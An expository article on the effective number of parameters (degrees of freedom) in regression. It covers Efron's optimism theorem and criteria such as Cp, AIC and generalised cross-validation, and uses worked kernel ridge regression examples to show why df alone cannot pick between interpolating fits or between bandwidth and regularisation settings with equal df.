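# Why the effective number of parameters cannot by itself select a good model

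## What the effective number of parameters measures

The effective number of parameters, also called the effective degrees of freedom (df), measures how closely a fitted regression model follows its data. A straight line fitted by least squares has df = 2, one for the slope and one for the intercept. Methods with no natural list of coefficients, such as averaging the outputs of the nearest data points, also have a df on the same scale, though it need not be a whole number. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, calls df a "quantitative description of the amount of fitting" that a procedure performs.

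Such a scale is useful because the settings of different methods are in different units. *Degrees of Freedom* (2014), a set of Carnegie Mellon University course notes, gives the example of choosing between kernel regression with a bandwidth of 1.5, a nearest-neighbour average over 10 points and a smoothing spline with a penalty of 0.417. Nobody can tell from those three numbers which method follows the data most closely, but the methods' df values are directly comparable. The measure also has an exact link to prediction error, and several standard criteria for choosing a model use it.

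### The regression set-up and its errors

Take n training points, each with an input x_i and an output y_i. The output is the value of an unknown function f plus noise:

y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i

The noise terms are independent of one another and of the inputs, with mean zero and variance σ². A fitting method turns the n points into a function f̂ that predicts the output at any input. The fitted value ŷ_i = f̂(x_i) is the prediction at the training input x_i.

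Three kinds of squared error matter here.

- The training error is the average of (y_i − ŷ_i)² over the training points.
- The fixed-input error keeps the training inputs but draws a fresh output y_i′ at each of them. It is the expected average of (y_i′ − ŷ_i)².
- The new-input error draws a fresh input x_0 as well, from the same distribution as the training inputs, and is the expected value of (y_0 − f̂(x_0))².

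An agronomist who will sow the same plots next year with the same doses of fertiliser faces the fixed-input error. Nearly everyone who uses machine learning faces the new-input error, as a bank does when it scores next year's loan applicants. The two settings are known as "fixed-X" and "random-X". Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, expect the two errors to be similar when f and f̂ are smooth and the data are plentiful for the number of input dimensions. Outside those conditions, the errors can differ greatly. The classical df applies to the fixed-X setting.

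Bias and variance are two sources of prediction error. If the experiment were repeated many times with the same inputs and new noise, f̂(x) would vary slightly each time. The bias at x is the average of those predictions minus f(x), and the variance is their spread around that average. The expected squared distance between f̂(x) and f(x) equals the squared bias plus the variance. Predicting a new noisy output adds σ², which no method can remove, to the expected squared error.

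### Linear smoothers

Many regression methods predict with a weighted sum of the training outputs:

f̂(x) = s(x)·y = s_1(x) y_1 + … + s_n(x) y_n

Here y is the vector of the n training outputs and s(x) is the weight vector at x. A method is a linear smoother if its weights depend on the inputs and the method's settings but not on the outputs. Its predictions are linear in y, though the fitted curve can have almost any shape as a function of x. The n-by-n smoother matrix S has the weight vectors at the n training inputs as its rows, so the fitted values are ŷ = Sy.

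Least squares is one example. Let X be the n-by-p matrix whose rows hold the p features of each training point, with linearly independent columns. The least-squares coefficients are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy and the fitted values are X times these coefficients, so S = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. This matrix projects y onto the p-dimensional space of output lists that linear combinations of the features can reproduce exactly.

The k-nearest-neighbours method averages the outputs of the k training points closest to x. Its weights are 1/k for those points and zero for the others.

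Kernel ridge regression needs a little more explanation. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)), equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart; the bandwidth ℓ sets the distance over which it falls. The method looks, among functions built out of the kernel, for the one with the smallest sum of squared training errors plus λ times a penalty on the size and roughness of the function. The regularisation strength λ shrinks the fit towards zero. The solution has a closed form,

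f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

where K holds the similarities between training inputs and k(x) those between x and each training input. The weight vector is therefore (K + λI)⁻¹k(x), and the smoother matrix is S = K(K + λI)⁻¹. An analyst who uses this method has two settings to choose, λ and ℓ.

*Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (Luan, Lee and Zhu, 2021) starts from the simple form that bias and variance take for every linear smoother. Let **f** be the list of true values f(x_1), …, f(x_n). The average prediction at x is s(x)·**f**, so the bias is s(x)·**f** − f(x). The variance is σ²‖s(x)‖², or σ² times the sum of the squared weights. With k nearest neighbours, the variance is σ²/k. A larger k reduces the variance but brings in points further from x, where f may have a different value.

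### From a covariance to a trace

The Stanford statistician Bradley Efron proved the theorem behind df in 1986 and gave the formal definition in 2004:

df = (1/σ²) × [Cov(y_1, ŷ_1) + … + Cov(y_n, ŷ_n)]

The covariances are taken over repeated draws of the noise, with the training inputs held fixed. Each one measures how much a fitted value varies with the output it is supposed to fit, and dividing by σ² removes the scale of the noise. When the noise is Gaussian and the fitted values vary smoothly with the outputs, Stein's lemma shows that df is the expected sum of the derivatives ∂ŷ_i/∂y_i, each of which measures how much a fitted value would change if its own output changed slightly.

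At one extreme, a method that predicts the mean of the training outputs everywhere has Cov(y_i, ŷ_i) = σ²/n at each of the n points, so df = 1. At the other, a method that copies each training output has Cov(y_i, ŷ_i) = σ² at each point, so df = n.

For a linear smoother the general calculation takes two lines. Since ŷ_i = S_i1 y_1 + … + S_in y_n, and different outputs have zero covariance, only one term survives:

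Cov(y_i, ŷ_i) = S_ii σ²

Summing over i and dividing by σ² gives df = S_11 + … + S_nn, the trace of S. Neither σ² nor the outputs appear in the result, so an analyst who knows the inputs and the settings can compute df before collecting any outputs.

For least squares, df is the trace of X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. Cyclically permuting the matrices in a product does not change its trace, so df is also the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX. This product is the p-by-p identity matrix, so df = p. The measure takes its name from this case.

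With k nearest neighbours, each training point is its own nearest neighbour if no two inputs coincide, so each diagonal entry of S is 1/k and df = n/k. For example, with 100 points and k = 20, df = 5.

The kernel ridge formula comes from the eigenvalues μ_1, …, μ_n of K. Along the i-th eigenvector, K multiplies by μ_i and (K + λI)⁻¹ divides by μ_i + λ. So S has the eigenvalue μ_i/(μ_i + λ) there, and because a trace is the sum of the eigenvalues,

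df = μ_1/(μ_1 + λ) + … + μ_n/(μ_n + λ)

The same formula applies to ordinary ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), but with the eigenvalues of XᵀX in place of those of K.

For example, two training inputs about two thirds of a bandwidth apart have a Gaussian similarity of 0.8. K then has the eigenvalue 1.8 for the direction in which both outputs rise together and 0.2 for the direction in which one rises as the other falls. With λ = 0.2, the fractions are 1.8/2.0 = 0.9 and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so df = 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. The fit reproduces 90 per cent of the average of the two outputs and half of the difference between them, so outputs of 3 and 1 become fitted values of 2.3 and 1.3. *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Janson, Fithian and Hastie, 2013) describes the trace as a sum of fractional degrees of freedom for directions that the fit shrinks but does not remove.

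Raising λ lowers every fraction, so df falls from n at λ = 0 (if K is invertible) towards 0. The bandwidth ℓ affects df by changing the eigenvalues, which always add up to n for a Gaussian kernel because every diagonal entry of K is 1. A tiny ℓ makes K nearly the identity matrix, with all eigenvalues near 1, so df is close to n/(1 + λ). A huge ℓ makes all the entries of K nearly equal, so one eigenvalue approaches n, the others approach 0, and df is close to n/(n + λ). For 100 points and λ = 1, those limits are 50 and just under 1. Between them, df falls steadily as ℓ grows, at least in the simulations of Gaussian kernel regression in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (Allerbo and Schön, 2026).

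Software sometimes reports a different quantity under a similar name. SAS's *The LOESS Procedure* lists three versions for its local regression routine: tr(S), tr(SᵀS) and 2tr(S) − tr(SᵀS). The second is the total variance of the fitted values divided by σ², and the third comes from the expected sum of squared residuals. All three equal p for least squares, where S is a projection, but they differ for a smoother that shrinks. In the two-point example, they are 1.4, 1.06 and 1.74. Only tr(S) matches Efron's covariance definition, so df means tr(S) for linear smoothers from here on.

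df describes one fitting procedure at one setting on one set of inputs, whereas learning theory's complexity measures, such as Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and Rademacher complexity, describe a whole class of functions that a method could return. Patil and colleagues point out that a linear model has the same Rademacher complexity whether the analyst fits it by least squares or with heavy ridge shrinkage, but its df differs. They consider this an advantage, because df responds to how the training went. Allerbo and Schön consider the same property a drawback, because a very flexible model can produce a very simple function, whose df may then be a poor guide to the model's flexibility.

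### Efron's optimism theorem

Training error, on average, underestimates fixed-input error. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, explains that this happens because the method places the fit near the observed points, and the same points are then used to check its accuracy. Efron's example is a professional football player's record of 100 field goal attempts. A logistic regression that predicted success from distance got 31 of the kicks wrong, and Efron estimated that this error rate of 0.310 was too low by only 0.012. When the rule was refitted to a random 20 of the kicks, it got 8 wrong, and the estimated shortfall rose to 0.066 because the same two coefficients were fitted to far fewer points.

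This shortfall is the optimism of the fit. For fixed inputs it equals the expected fixed-input error minus the expected training error. With squared error the theorem is:

optimism = 2σ² df / n

The proof, in the version that Janson and colleagues give, looks at one training point at a time. Write f_i for f(x_i).

1. Take a fresh output y_i′ at x_i and expand the square around f_i:

   E(y_i′ − ŷ_i)² = E(y_i′ − f_i)² + 2E[(y_i′ − f_i)(f_i − ŷ_i)] + E(f_i − ŷ_i)²

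The first term is σ². The middle term is zero because y_i′ − f_i is new noise with mean zero, independent of the training data and therefore of ŷ_i. This leaves σ² + E(f_i − ŷ_i)².

2. Expand the error on the training output in the same way:

   E(y_i − ŷ_i)² = σ² + 2E[(y_i − f_i)(f_i − ŷ_i)] + E(f_i − ŷ_i)²

This time the middle term remains, since ŷ_i depends on y_i. The noise y_i − f_i has mean zero and f_i is a constant, so the term equals −2Cov(y_i, ŷ_i).

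3. Subtract the training result from the fresh one. Both σ² and E(f_i − ŷ_i)² cancel, and the difference is 2Cov(y_i, ŷ_i). Averaging over the n points gives (2/n) times the sum of the covariances, and by the definition of df that is 2σ² df/n.

The argument holds for any fitting method, as long as the fresh outputs are measured at the same inputs with independent noise of the same variance. It does not require a linear smoother, Gaussian noise or a model that contains the true f.

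The term E(f_i − ŷ_i)², which contains any bias the fit has at the training inputs, cancels in the last step. Luan and colleagues show for linear smoothers that the same squared bias, ‖**f** − S**f**‖²/n, appears in both the training error and the fixed-input error. Two smoothers with equal traces therefore have equal optimism even if one tracks f closely and the other misses it badly, so df cannot show which one to choose.

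The theorem also gives "effective number of parameters" a literal meaning. Least squares on d independent features has an optimism of 2σ²d/n, so the df of any method is, as Patil and colleagues put it, the number of features at which least squares would have the same optimism.

### Penalties built on df

Rearranging the theorem gives an estimate of the fixed-input error from training data alone:

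training error + 2σ² df / n

This quantity, averaged over the noise, equals the expected fixed-input error. For least squares, where df = p, it is the criterion Cp, which Colin Mallows published in 1973. The same formula works for other linear smoothers with the trace of S in place of p. An analyst computes the quantity for each candidate setting and chooses the setting that gives the smallest value.

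In a later survey, *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021), Efron fits a fourth-degree polynomial, which has five coefficients, to 20 simulated points with noise variance 2. The training error is 1.99 and the penalty is 2 × 2 × 5/20 = 1.00, so Cp is 2.99. Because the data are simulated, Efron can also compute the curve's true fixed-input error, which is 2.40. The two values differ because the theorem concerns averages over many draws of the noise, and the estimate for a single data set can be well off. In Efron's simulations with medical data, the estimates tended to fall when the true error of the individual fit rose.

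The noise variance is usually unknown outside a simulation, so Cp needs an estimate of it. In Efron's example, dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − p = 15 gives an estimate of 2.65, and Cp becomes about 3.3.

Akaike's information criterion (AIC) favours the model with the smallest value of −2 log-likelihood + 2p, where the likelihood is the probability (or probability density) that the fitted model assigns to the observed data. With Gaussian noise of known variance, −2 log-likelihood equals n/σ² times the training error, plus a constant. Replacing p with df then makes AIC equal to n/σ² times Cp, plus the same constant, so the two criteria rank models identically. For other kinds of data, the parameter count p is only a large-sample approximation to the covariance penalty and can be inaccurate. When Efron simulated outcomes for 200 transplant patients and fitted a logistic regression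 with 17 coefficients, the estimated covariance penalty averaged 23.08.

Generalised cross-validation does without σ². Its formula is

training error / (1 − df/n)²

When df is small compared with n, the divisor inflates the training error by a factor of about 1 + 2df/n. The result is close to Cp with the training error used in place of σ². For Efron's polynomial, the score is 1.99/(1 − 5/20)² = 3.54. The method is closely related to leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each point from all the others and gives 3.59 on the same data.

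### Where the idea came from

"Degrees of freedom" originally meant the number of dimensions in which a random vector can vary. In least squares, the fitted values vary in p dimensions and the residuals in the remaining n − p. The number of free coefficients is p, which also determines the total variance of the fitted values (pσ²) and the size of Mallows's penalty. In ridge regression and smoothing splines, the coefficients are not all free, so a single count no longer gives all three quantities. In the 1980s Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani, among others, adopted the trace of the smoother matrix to replace p. Efron's 1986 theorem kept only the link between degrees of freedom and optimism, and extended it to arbitrary prediction rules.

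John Moody, then at Yale, carried the idea over to neural networks. Moody (1991), in *The Effective Number of Parameters*, considered networks trained with weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, and derived an approximate relation of the same form as Efron's:

expected test error ≈ expected training error + 2σ_eff² p_eff(λ) / n

Here σ_eff² is an effective noise variance, which equals σ² when the noise is uniform across inputs. The effective number of parameters, p_eff(λ), is the trace of a generalised smoother matrix, which combines the sensitivity of the training error to outputs and weights with the curvature of the training objective. The approximation is accurate to second order in the noise. p_eff falls as the weight decay λ grows. For a nonlinear network, it generally differs from the number of weights.

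Moody checked the formula on a sum of three sigmoids (S-shaped curves), fitted to sets of 50 noisy points from a function of the same form. The value of p_eff implied by the measured gap between test and training error agreed with the formula to within experimental error. A simpler version of the formula, which treats the network as linear in its weights, failed except under very strong weight decay. Moody reused the training inputs in the test sets because the distribution of inputs is generally unknown, and offered the result as a proxy for the error on new data. The neural-network version is therefore restricted to fixed inputs, like the statistical one.

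### A penalty or a target

Cp, AIC and generalised cross-validation combine the training error with a penalty based on df. The training error contains information about bias that df does not. For example, the nearest-neighbour fit with the lowest df averages all n outputs (k = n). If f varies a good deal, this fit has a large training error, and the combined score will favour a smaller k.

An analyst can also choose df in advance, say df = 5, and solve for the setting that gives it. For nearest neighbours with 100 points, that setting is k = 20. In kernel ridge regression with a chosen bandwidth, exactly one λ makes the sum of μ_i/(μ_i + λ) equal 5, provided that K has more than five nonzero eigenvalues. Giving different methods the same df is a sensible way to make them comparable, and for a linear smoother it requires no outputs.

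The effective number of parameters (df) is much weaker as a way of choosing the model itself. Allerbo and Schön (2025), in *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?*, grant that a preset df often works relatively well, but object that it is unclear which value to aim for. They also object that where a method has more than one setting, as kernel ridge regression does, different combinations can have the same df yet differ greatly in how well they predict.

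The objections show that df alone cannot select a good model, but they do not contradict Efron's theorem. Choosing a model by a target df ignores the training error, which could reveal a poor match to f. Even the training error cannot distinguish between fits that pass exactly through the data, and neither can df, which equals n for all of them.

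## Why every fit that passes through the data gets the same count

An interpolating fit passes exactly through every training point. Methods that produce one include one-nearest-neighbour regression, joining the points with straight lines, and fitting a polynomial with as many coefficients as there are points. Kernel ridge regression also interpolates when λ = 0 and K is invertible.

### The proof

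The quickest proof that all of these fits have df = n uses the covariance definition. If the method interpolates, then ŷ_i = y_i for every draw of the noise, so

Cov(y_i, ŷ_i) = Cov(y_i, y_i) = Var(y_i) = σ²

The n covariances add up to nσ², and dividing by σ² gives df = n. The argument does not depend on how the method works, so it holds for a neural network trained to zero error as well as for an interpolating polynomial.

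For a linear smoother, the count also follows from the smoother matrix S. Interpolation means that Sy = y for every list of outputs y. If y has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, then Sy is the j-th column of S, and it must equal y. Every column of S is therefore the matching column of the identity matrix, so S = I and its trace is n. Kernel ridge regression with λ = 0 gives the same result directly, since S = K(K + 0)⁻¹ = I.

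Both proofs apply only to methods that interpolate the data whatever the noise turns out to be. If three points happen to lie on a straight line, the least-squares line has zero training error, but its df is still 2 because another draw of the noise would move the points off the line.

The matrix S holds the weight vectors at the training inputs only, so S = I does not restrict the weight vector s(x) anywhere else. Luan and colleagues give four rules for predicting between two neighbouring inputs, all with S = I. Let z be the fraction of the way from the left input to the right one. The nearest-neighbour rule gives the left output a weight of 1 up to the halfway point and 0 after it. The other three rules give it weights of 1 − z (a straight line), 1 − z² and cos(πz/2). In each rule, the right output gets the remaining weight. If the left output is 4 and the right output is 0, the predictions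 a quarter of the way across are 4, 3, 3.75 and about 3.70.

Once a fit passes through the data, adding coefficients doesn't change the df either. In a simulation, Patil and colleagues fit least squares models with 1 to 300 features to 100 training points. Beyond 100 features, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and the method picked the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The df rose by one with each feature up to 100 and then stayed at 100.

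### Ties in Cp, AIC and BIC

Criteria that add a penalty to the training error cannot separate these fits, because both parts are equal. For any interpolating fit,

Cp = 0 + 2σ²n/n = 2σ²

With Gaussian noise of known variance σ² and df as the parameter count, AIC equals (n/σ²)Cp + n log(2πσ²). For every fit that passes through the data, this is n log(2πσ²) + 2n.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has a penalty of p log n where AIC has 2p. *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime* (2023) explains that BIC ranks models by an approximation to their marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the possible parameter values. With df again as the count, the BIC of an interpolating fit is n log(2πσ²) + n log n. With ten points and a noise standard deviation of 0.3, every interpolating fit has a Cp of 0.18, an AIC of 14.3 and a BIC of 17.3.

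Estimating σ² from the fit makes the problem worse. The usual estimate divides the sum of squared residuals by n − df, which is 0/0 here, and generalised cross-validation is also 0/0 at λ = 0. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the training error, so −2 log-likelihood contains the term n log(training error), which falls to minus infinity for an interpolating fit. All such fits still tie, and they now score better than every fit that leaves a residual.

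An analyst could break the tie by using the raw number of coefficients, p. The likelihoods would still be equal, so AIC and BIC would both choose the interpolating model with the fewest coefficients, normally p = n. That is often a poor choice, since Luan and colleagues note that models just past the point where interpolation begins can have remarkably high prediction error.

The theory behind BIC does not cover these models. According to *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026), the link between BIC and the marginal likelihood relies on a fixed number of parameters and a likelihood that curves downwards in every direction from its peak. Models with more parameters than data points tend to have flat directions, along which the parameters can change without affecting the likelihood. *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (Hodgkinson,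 van der Heide and colleagues, 2023) proposes a separate criterion for this case.

### Ten points and three bandwidths

Allerbo and Schön show how much fits can differ in appearance when they have the same effective number of parameters. They drew ten inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and set each output to sin(2πx) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3. They then fitted kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel and λ = 0, using bandwidths of 1.3, 0.16 and 0.01, and computed each curve at 1,000 evenly spaced inputs.

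All three curves pass through all ten points, so each has df = 10. One makes reasonable predictions between the points, but the other two, in the paper's words, "greatly over- or underfit between observations".

The similarity that each kernel assigns to inputs 0.2 apart, roughly the typical gap between neighbours, shows which bandwidth does what.

| Bandwidth ℓ | Similarity at distance 0.2 | df | Curve between the points |
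|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.99 | 10 | Swings widely |
| 0.16 | 0.46 | 10 | Moves smoothly from point to point |
| 0.01 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | 10 | Falls to zero |

### Two points by hand

An example with two training points shows most of the behavior. Let ρ be the kernel similarity between the two inputs, and let both outputs be 1. With λ = 0, the prediction at x is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y.

1. The coefficients K⁻¹y are two numbers a and b that reproduce the outputs, so a + ρb = 1 and ρa + b = 1. The solution is a = b = 1/(1 + ρ).

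2. The midpoint is half as far from each input as the inputs are from each other. A Gaussian kernel depends on the squared distance, which is a quarter as large, so the similarity between the midpoint and each input is ρ^(1/4).

3. The midpoint prediction is the sum of the two coefficients times that similarity:

   f̂(midpoint) = 2ρ^(1/4)/(1 + ρ)

For ρ = 0.9, where the inputs are about half a bandwidth apart, the midpoint prediction is 1.03. For ρ = 0.0001, where they are a little over four bandwidths apart, it is 0.20. In both cases the fitted values are 1 and 1, S is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, and df = 2. The midpoint prediction peaks at 1.14 when ρ = 1/3 and approaches zero as ρ does, while df stays at 2.

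The kernel carries information from one input to another only through their similarity. When the kernel is narrow, with a tiny ρ, K is close to the identity matrix, so each coefficient is close to the output at its training point. The fit is then a separate bump at each training point, and the prediction is near zero for any input outside all the bumps.

In the ten-point example with ℓ = 0.01, the similarity falls to about 0.01 at a distance of 0.03. At most 30 per cent of the interval lies within that distance of a training input. Over the rest, the curve is close to zero unless two of the inputs nearly coincide.

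The same happens with real data. Allerbo (2023), in *Changing the Kernel During Training Leads to Double Descent in Kernel Regression*, fitted kernel ridge regression with a fixed λ of 0.001 to four data sets, including ones on electricity consumption and daily temperatures. As the bandwidth shrank towards zero, the training error vanished and the test error approached that of always predicting the average, which was zero because the outputs were centred.

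### Why a wide kernel swings

The opposite problem arises when the outputs differ. If ρ is still 0.9 but the outputs are 1 and −1, the coefficients are 1/(1 − ρ) = 10 and −10. The two kernel functions have almost the same height at both inputs, so the fit can reproduce a difference of 2 only by subtracting a large multiple of one from a large multiple of the other. These multiples cancel to give exactly 1 and −1 at the training inputs, but they may not cancel as well elsewhere. At a point as far beyond the second input as the second is from the first, the similarities to the two inputs are ρ⁴ = 0.656 and ρ = 0.9, so the prediction is 10 × 0.656 − 10 × 0.9 = −2.44. With ρ = 0.0001 and the same outputs, the prediction there is −0.0001.

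Driscoll and Fornberg showed in 2002 that, under certain conditions, a curve interpolating data in one dimension with a Gaussian kernel approaches the ordinary interpolating polynomial as the bandwidth grows. For ten points, that polynomial has degree nine. More points raise the degree and give the curve more room to swing. *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (Barthelmé, Amblard and colleagues, 2022) builds on this result.

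High-degree polynomials through evenly spaced points tend to oscillate near the ends of the interval. This is called Runge's phenomenon, and *Research on Interpolation and Data Fitting* (2022) illustrates it with the function 1/(1 + 25x²). Extra coefficients do not always prevent it. For some target functions, *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation* (2026) reports numerical signs of similar behaviour in polynomials with more coefficients than data points.

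Noise makes the swings larger, and the weight vector shows by how much. Take ten evenly spaced inputs and the degree-nine polynomial through them. Halfway between the first two inputs, the weights on the ten outputs are

0.19, 1.67, −2.23, 3.12, −3.34, 2.60, −1.42, 0.51, −0.11, 0.01

The weights add up to 1, but their squares add up to 37.7. The variance of a linear smoother's prediction is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives this prediction a standard deviation of about 1.8. The sine curve itself stays between −1 and 1. In the middle gap, the squared weights add up to 0.77, and the standard deviation is 0.26. None of these weights enters df, because they belong to inputs outside the training set.

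A bandwidth of 1.3 on an interval of length 2 does not reach the polynomial limit, but it makes neighbouring kernel functions nearly indistinguishable. At the intermediate bandwidth of 0.16, neighbouring points are similar enough to inform the prediction between them and different enough for modest coefficients to reproduce the outputs.

The swings also depend on the kernel's shape. The Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/ℓ), has a sharp peak where the Gaussian kernel has a rounded one. In Allerbo's experiments, it tended to join the observations with nearly straight lines. For this kernel, the two-point formula becomes 2√ρ/(1 + ρ), which never exceeds 1 and is 0.999 at ρ = 0.9. An interpolating fit with a wide Laplace kernel can therefore swing very little between observations, and it too has df = n.

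### The limits of zero and infinite bandwidth

A reader of Allerbo's paper could easily get the impression that df does distinguish between bandwidths at λ = 0. For any kernel that equals 1 at distance zero and falls to 0 at infinite distance, Allerbo derives the same df limits as for the Gaussian kernel, n/(n + λ) at infinite bandwidth and n/(1 + λ) at zero, along with the fits that go with them:

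- At infinite bandwidth, the fit is the mean of the outputs, multiplied by n/(n + λ), at every input.
- At zero bandwidth, the fit is y_i/(1 + λ) at each training input and zero everywhere else.

Without regularisation, the effective number of parameters becomes 1 at infinite bandwidth and n at zero bandwidth. Allerbo concludes that an infinite bandwidth gives the simplest possible model and a zero bandwidth the most complex.

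The value df = 1 holds only at infinity, however. For a Gaussian kernel and distinct inputs, K is invertible at every finite bandwidth, so at λ = 0 the df is n for a bandwidth of 1.3, of 1,000 or of a billion. The two-point case shows where the jump comes from. The eigenvalues of K are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, so

df = (1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ + λ) + (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + λ)

If λ = 0, both fractions equal 1 for any ρ below 1, so df stays at 2 however wide the kernel becomes. At infinite bandwidth, ρ = 1 and the second fraction is 0/λ, which is zero for every positive λ, so df approaches 1 as λ shrinks to zero. If ρ = 1 and λ = 0, the second fraction is 0/0 and K has no inverse. The limit of df is therefore 2 if λ goes to 0 first and 1 if ρ goes to 1 first.

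The fitted curves differ in the same way. Suppose the two outputs are 1 and −1, and consider the prediction beyond the second point, at a distance equal to the spacing between the points. At λ = 0, this prediction approaches −3 as the bandwidth grows, which is the value on the straight line through the two points. The infinite-bandwidth fit predicts the mean, zero.

Even slight regularisation changes how a wide kernel fits the data. Allerbo fitted 20 noisy points from the same sine curve with λ = 0.001. At a bandwidth of 1, the fit was too simple and missed the training points, while at 0.1 it nearly interpolated them and made extreme predictions between them. Allerbo and Schön's fit swings at a bandwidth of 1.3 because their λ is exactly zero.

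Rounding in computer arithmetic makes the distinction even less clear. For ten evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1 and a bandwidth of 1.3, the smallest eigenvalue of K is of the order of 10⁻¹³ and the largest is close to 10. Standard double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, so rounding errors can noticeably affect the computed inverse of K. Barthelmé and colleagues warn that the calculation may fail, and that practitioners often add a small constant, called a nugget, to the diagonal of K to prevent this.

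A nugget acts much like a small λ. In the paper's example, a nugget of 10⁻⁶ hid some of the useful eigenvectors and distorted the computed df at large bandwidths. In the ten-point case, the same nugget would lower df from 10 to about 6. If software reports a df well below n for a fit with λ nominally zero, the likely cause is a nugget or rounding error, and the fit may no longer pass exactly through the data.

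### A defence of the count

A defender of df can argue that the equal scores are correct, because the measure comes from Efron's theorem on fixed-input error, which is the same for every interpolating fit. Such a fit predicts y_i at x_i. A fresh output y_i′ at x_i is independent of y_i and has the same mean, so the difference between them has variance 2σ². Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, splits this total into a bias of zero, a variance of σ² and another σ² from the fresh noise, and these values don't depend on the model's parameters or training. Patil and colleagues accept that if df should describe only fixed-input optimism, its value of n for every interpolating fit is no cause for concern.

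The defence is sound for the agronomist who will sow the same plots and apply the same doses next year. In the sine example, all three bandwidths have a fixed-input error of 2 × 0.09 = 0.18, and nobody needs a prediction between the ten inputs, so the choice among the three curves makes no difference. The analyst should compare them with smoother fits. Cp can do that, because any fit with an expected Cp below 0.18 predicts next year's outputs better than copying this year's outputs does.

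Most predictions, however, are for new inputs, as Curth says of modern machine learning. A new input in the sine example will almost certainly fall between the training points, where the three curves disagree. A curve that was zero everywhere would have a new-input error of 0.59, with 0.5 from the average squared height of the sine wave and 0.09 from the noise. The curve with ℓ = 0.01 is near zero over most of the interval, yet its fixed-input error is 0.18, the same as the good fit's. The equal df values are correct for the training inputs, but an analyst who must predict elsewhere cannot use them to choose ℓ = 0.16 over ℓ = 0.01.

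Avoiding exact interpolation does not remove the difficulty, because different combinations of bandwidth and a positive λ can also have equal df.

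## Equal counts from different settings of regularisation and bandwidth

Kernel ridge regression produces equal-scoring fits at every value of df between 0 and n, not only at df = n.

### One equation in two unknowns

At any fixed bandwidth for which K is invertible, df falls continuously from n towards 0 as λ grows, so exactly one λ meets each target in between. With ten points and a target of df = 5, for example, the settings that satisfy

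μ_1(ℓ)/(μ_1(ℓ) + λ) + … + μ_10(ℓ)/(μ_10(ℓ) + λ) = 5

therefore form a curve in the (λ, ℓ) plane. Barthelmé and colleagues call these "iso-freedom curves". Their second setting is the height of the kernel, not λ, but multiplying a kernel by a constant changes S in the same way as dividing λ by that constant.

Allerbo's limits for extreme bandwidths give the two ends of a curve. The zero-bandwidth limit, n/(1 + λ), equals a target of m when λ = n/m − 1, so λ is 1 in the example. The infinite-bandwidth limit, n/(n + λ), cannot exceed 1, so for any target of 1 or more, λ must shrink towards zero as the kernel widens.

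Widening the kernel without lowering λ moves the fit off the curve of settings with equal counts. Allerbo and Jörnsten (2022), in *Bandwidth Selection for Gaussian Kernel Ridge Regression via Jacobian Control*, choose the bandwidth using an approximate measure of how steep the fitted function is. At λ = 0, this measure grows without limit for both very small and very large bandwidths. With any positive λ, it goes to zero as the bandwidth grows, and the fit becomes too simple to capture the pattern in the data.

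### Two points at df = 1

The two-point case gives the curve in closed form. With similarity ρ between the two training inputs, the share of the outputs' common level that the fit keeps and the share of their difference must add up to 1:

(1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ + λ) + (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + λ) = 1

Multiplying through by both denominators turns the left side into 2(1 − ρ²) + 2λ and the right side into (1 − ρ²) + 2λ + λ². The terms in 2λ cancel, and what remains is

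λ = √(1 − ρ²)

If both outputs are 1, the prediction halfway between the inputs is 2ρ^(1/4)/(1 + ρ + λ), by the same steps as for the interpolating fit. The table lists points along the curve, from a wide Gaussian kernel to a narrow one.

| Similarity ρ | Bandwidth ÷ spacing of inputs | λ | Common level kept | Difference kept | Midpoint prediction, outputs 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 0.14 | 93% | 7% | 0.94 |
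| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.44 | 81% | 19% | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 63% | 37% | 0.71 |
| 0.0001 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% | 0.10 |

All four fits have df = 1. When both outputs are 1, the wide kernel (ρ = 0.9) gives fitted values of 0.81, and the curve stays at about that height between the points. The narrow kernel (ρ = 0.0001) gives fitted values of 0.50, and the curve drops to 0.10 between the points. When the outputs are 1 and −1, the narrow kernel fits the data more closely, with fitted values of 0.50 and −0.50 against 0.19 and −0.19 for the wide one.

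For wide kernels, √(1 − ρ²) is close to the spacing of the inputs divided by ℓ, so doubling the bandwidth requires halving λ to keep df the same. On logarithmic axes, this part of the curve is a straight line with a slope of −1. Barthelmé and colleagues show that equal-df curves generally become straight on these axes at large bandwidths, with whole-number slopes.

### Shrinkage factors with the same sum

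The trace is the sum of the shrinkage factors, so it does not show which direction each factor belongs to. Keeping half of the common level and half of the difference gives the same total, df = 1, as keeping 81 per cent of the common level and 19 per cent of the difference. At the λ used for the 81/19 split, a kernel that gave the two inputs a similarity of −0.9 would reverse those percentages and still have df = 1.

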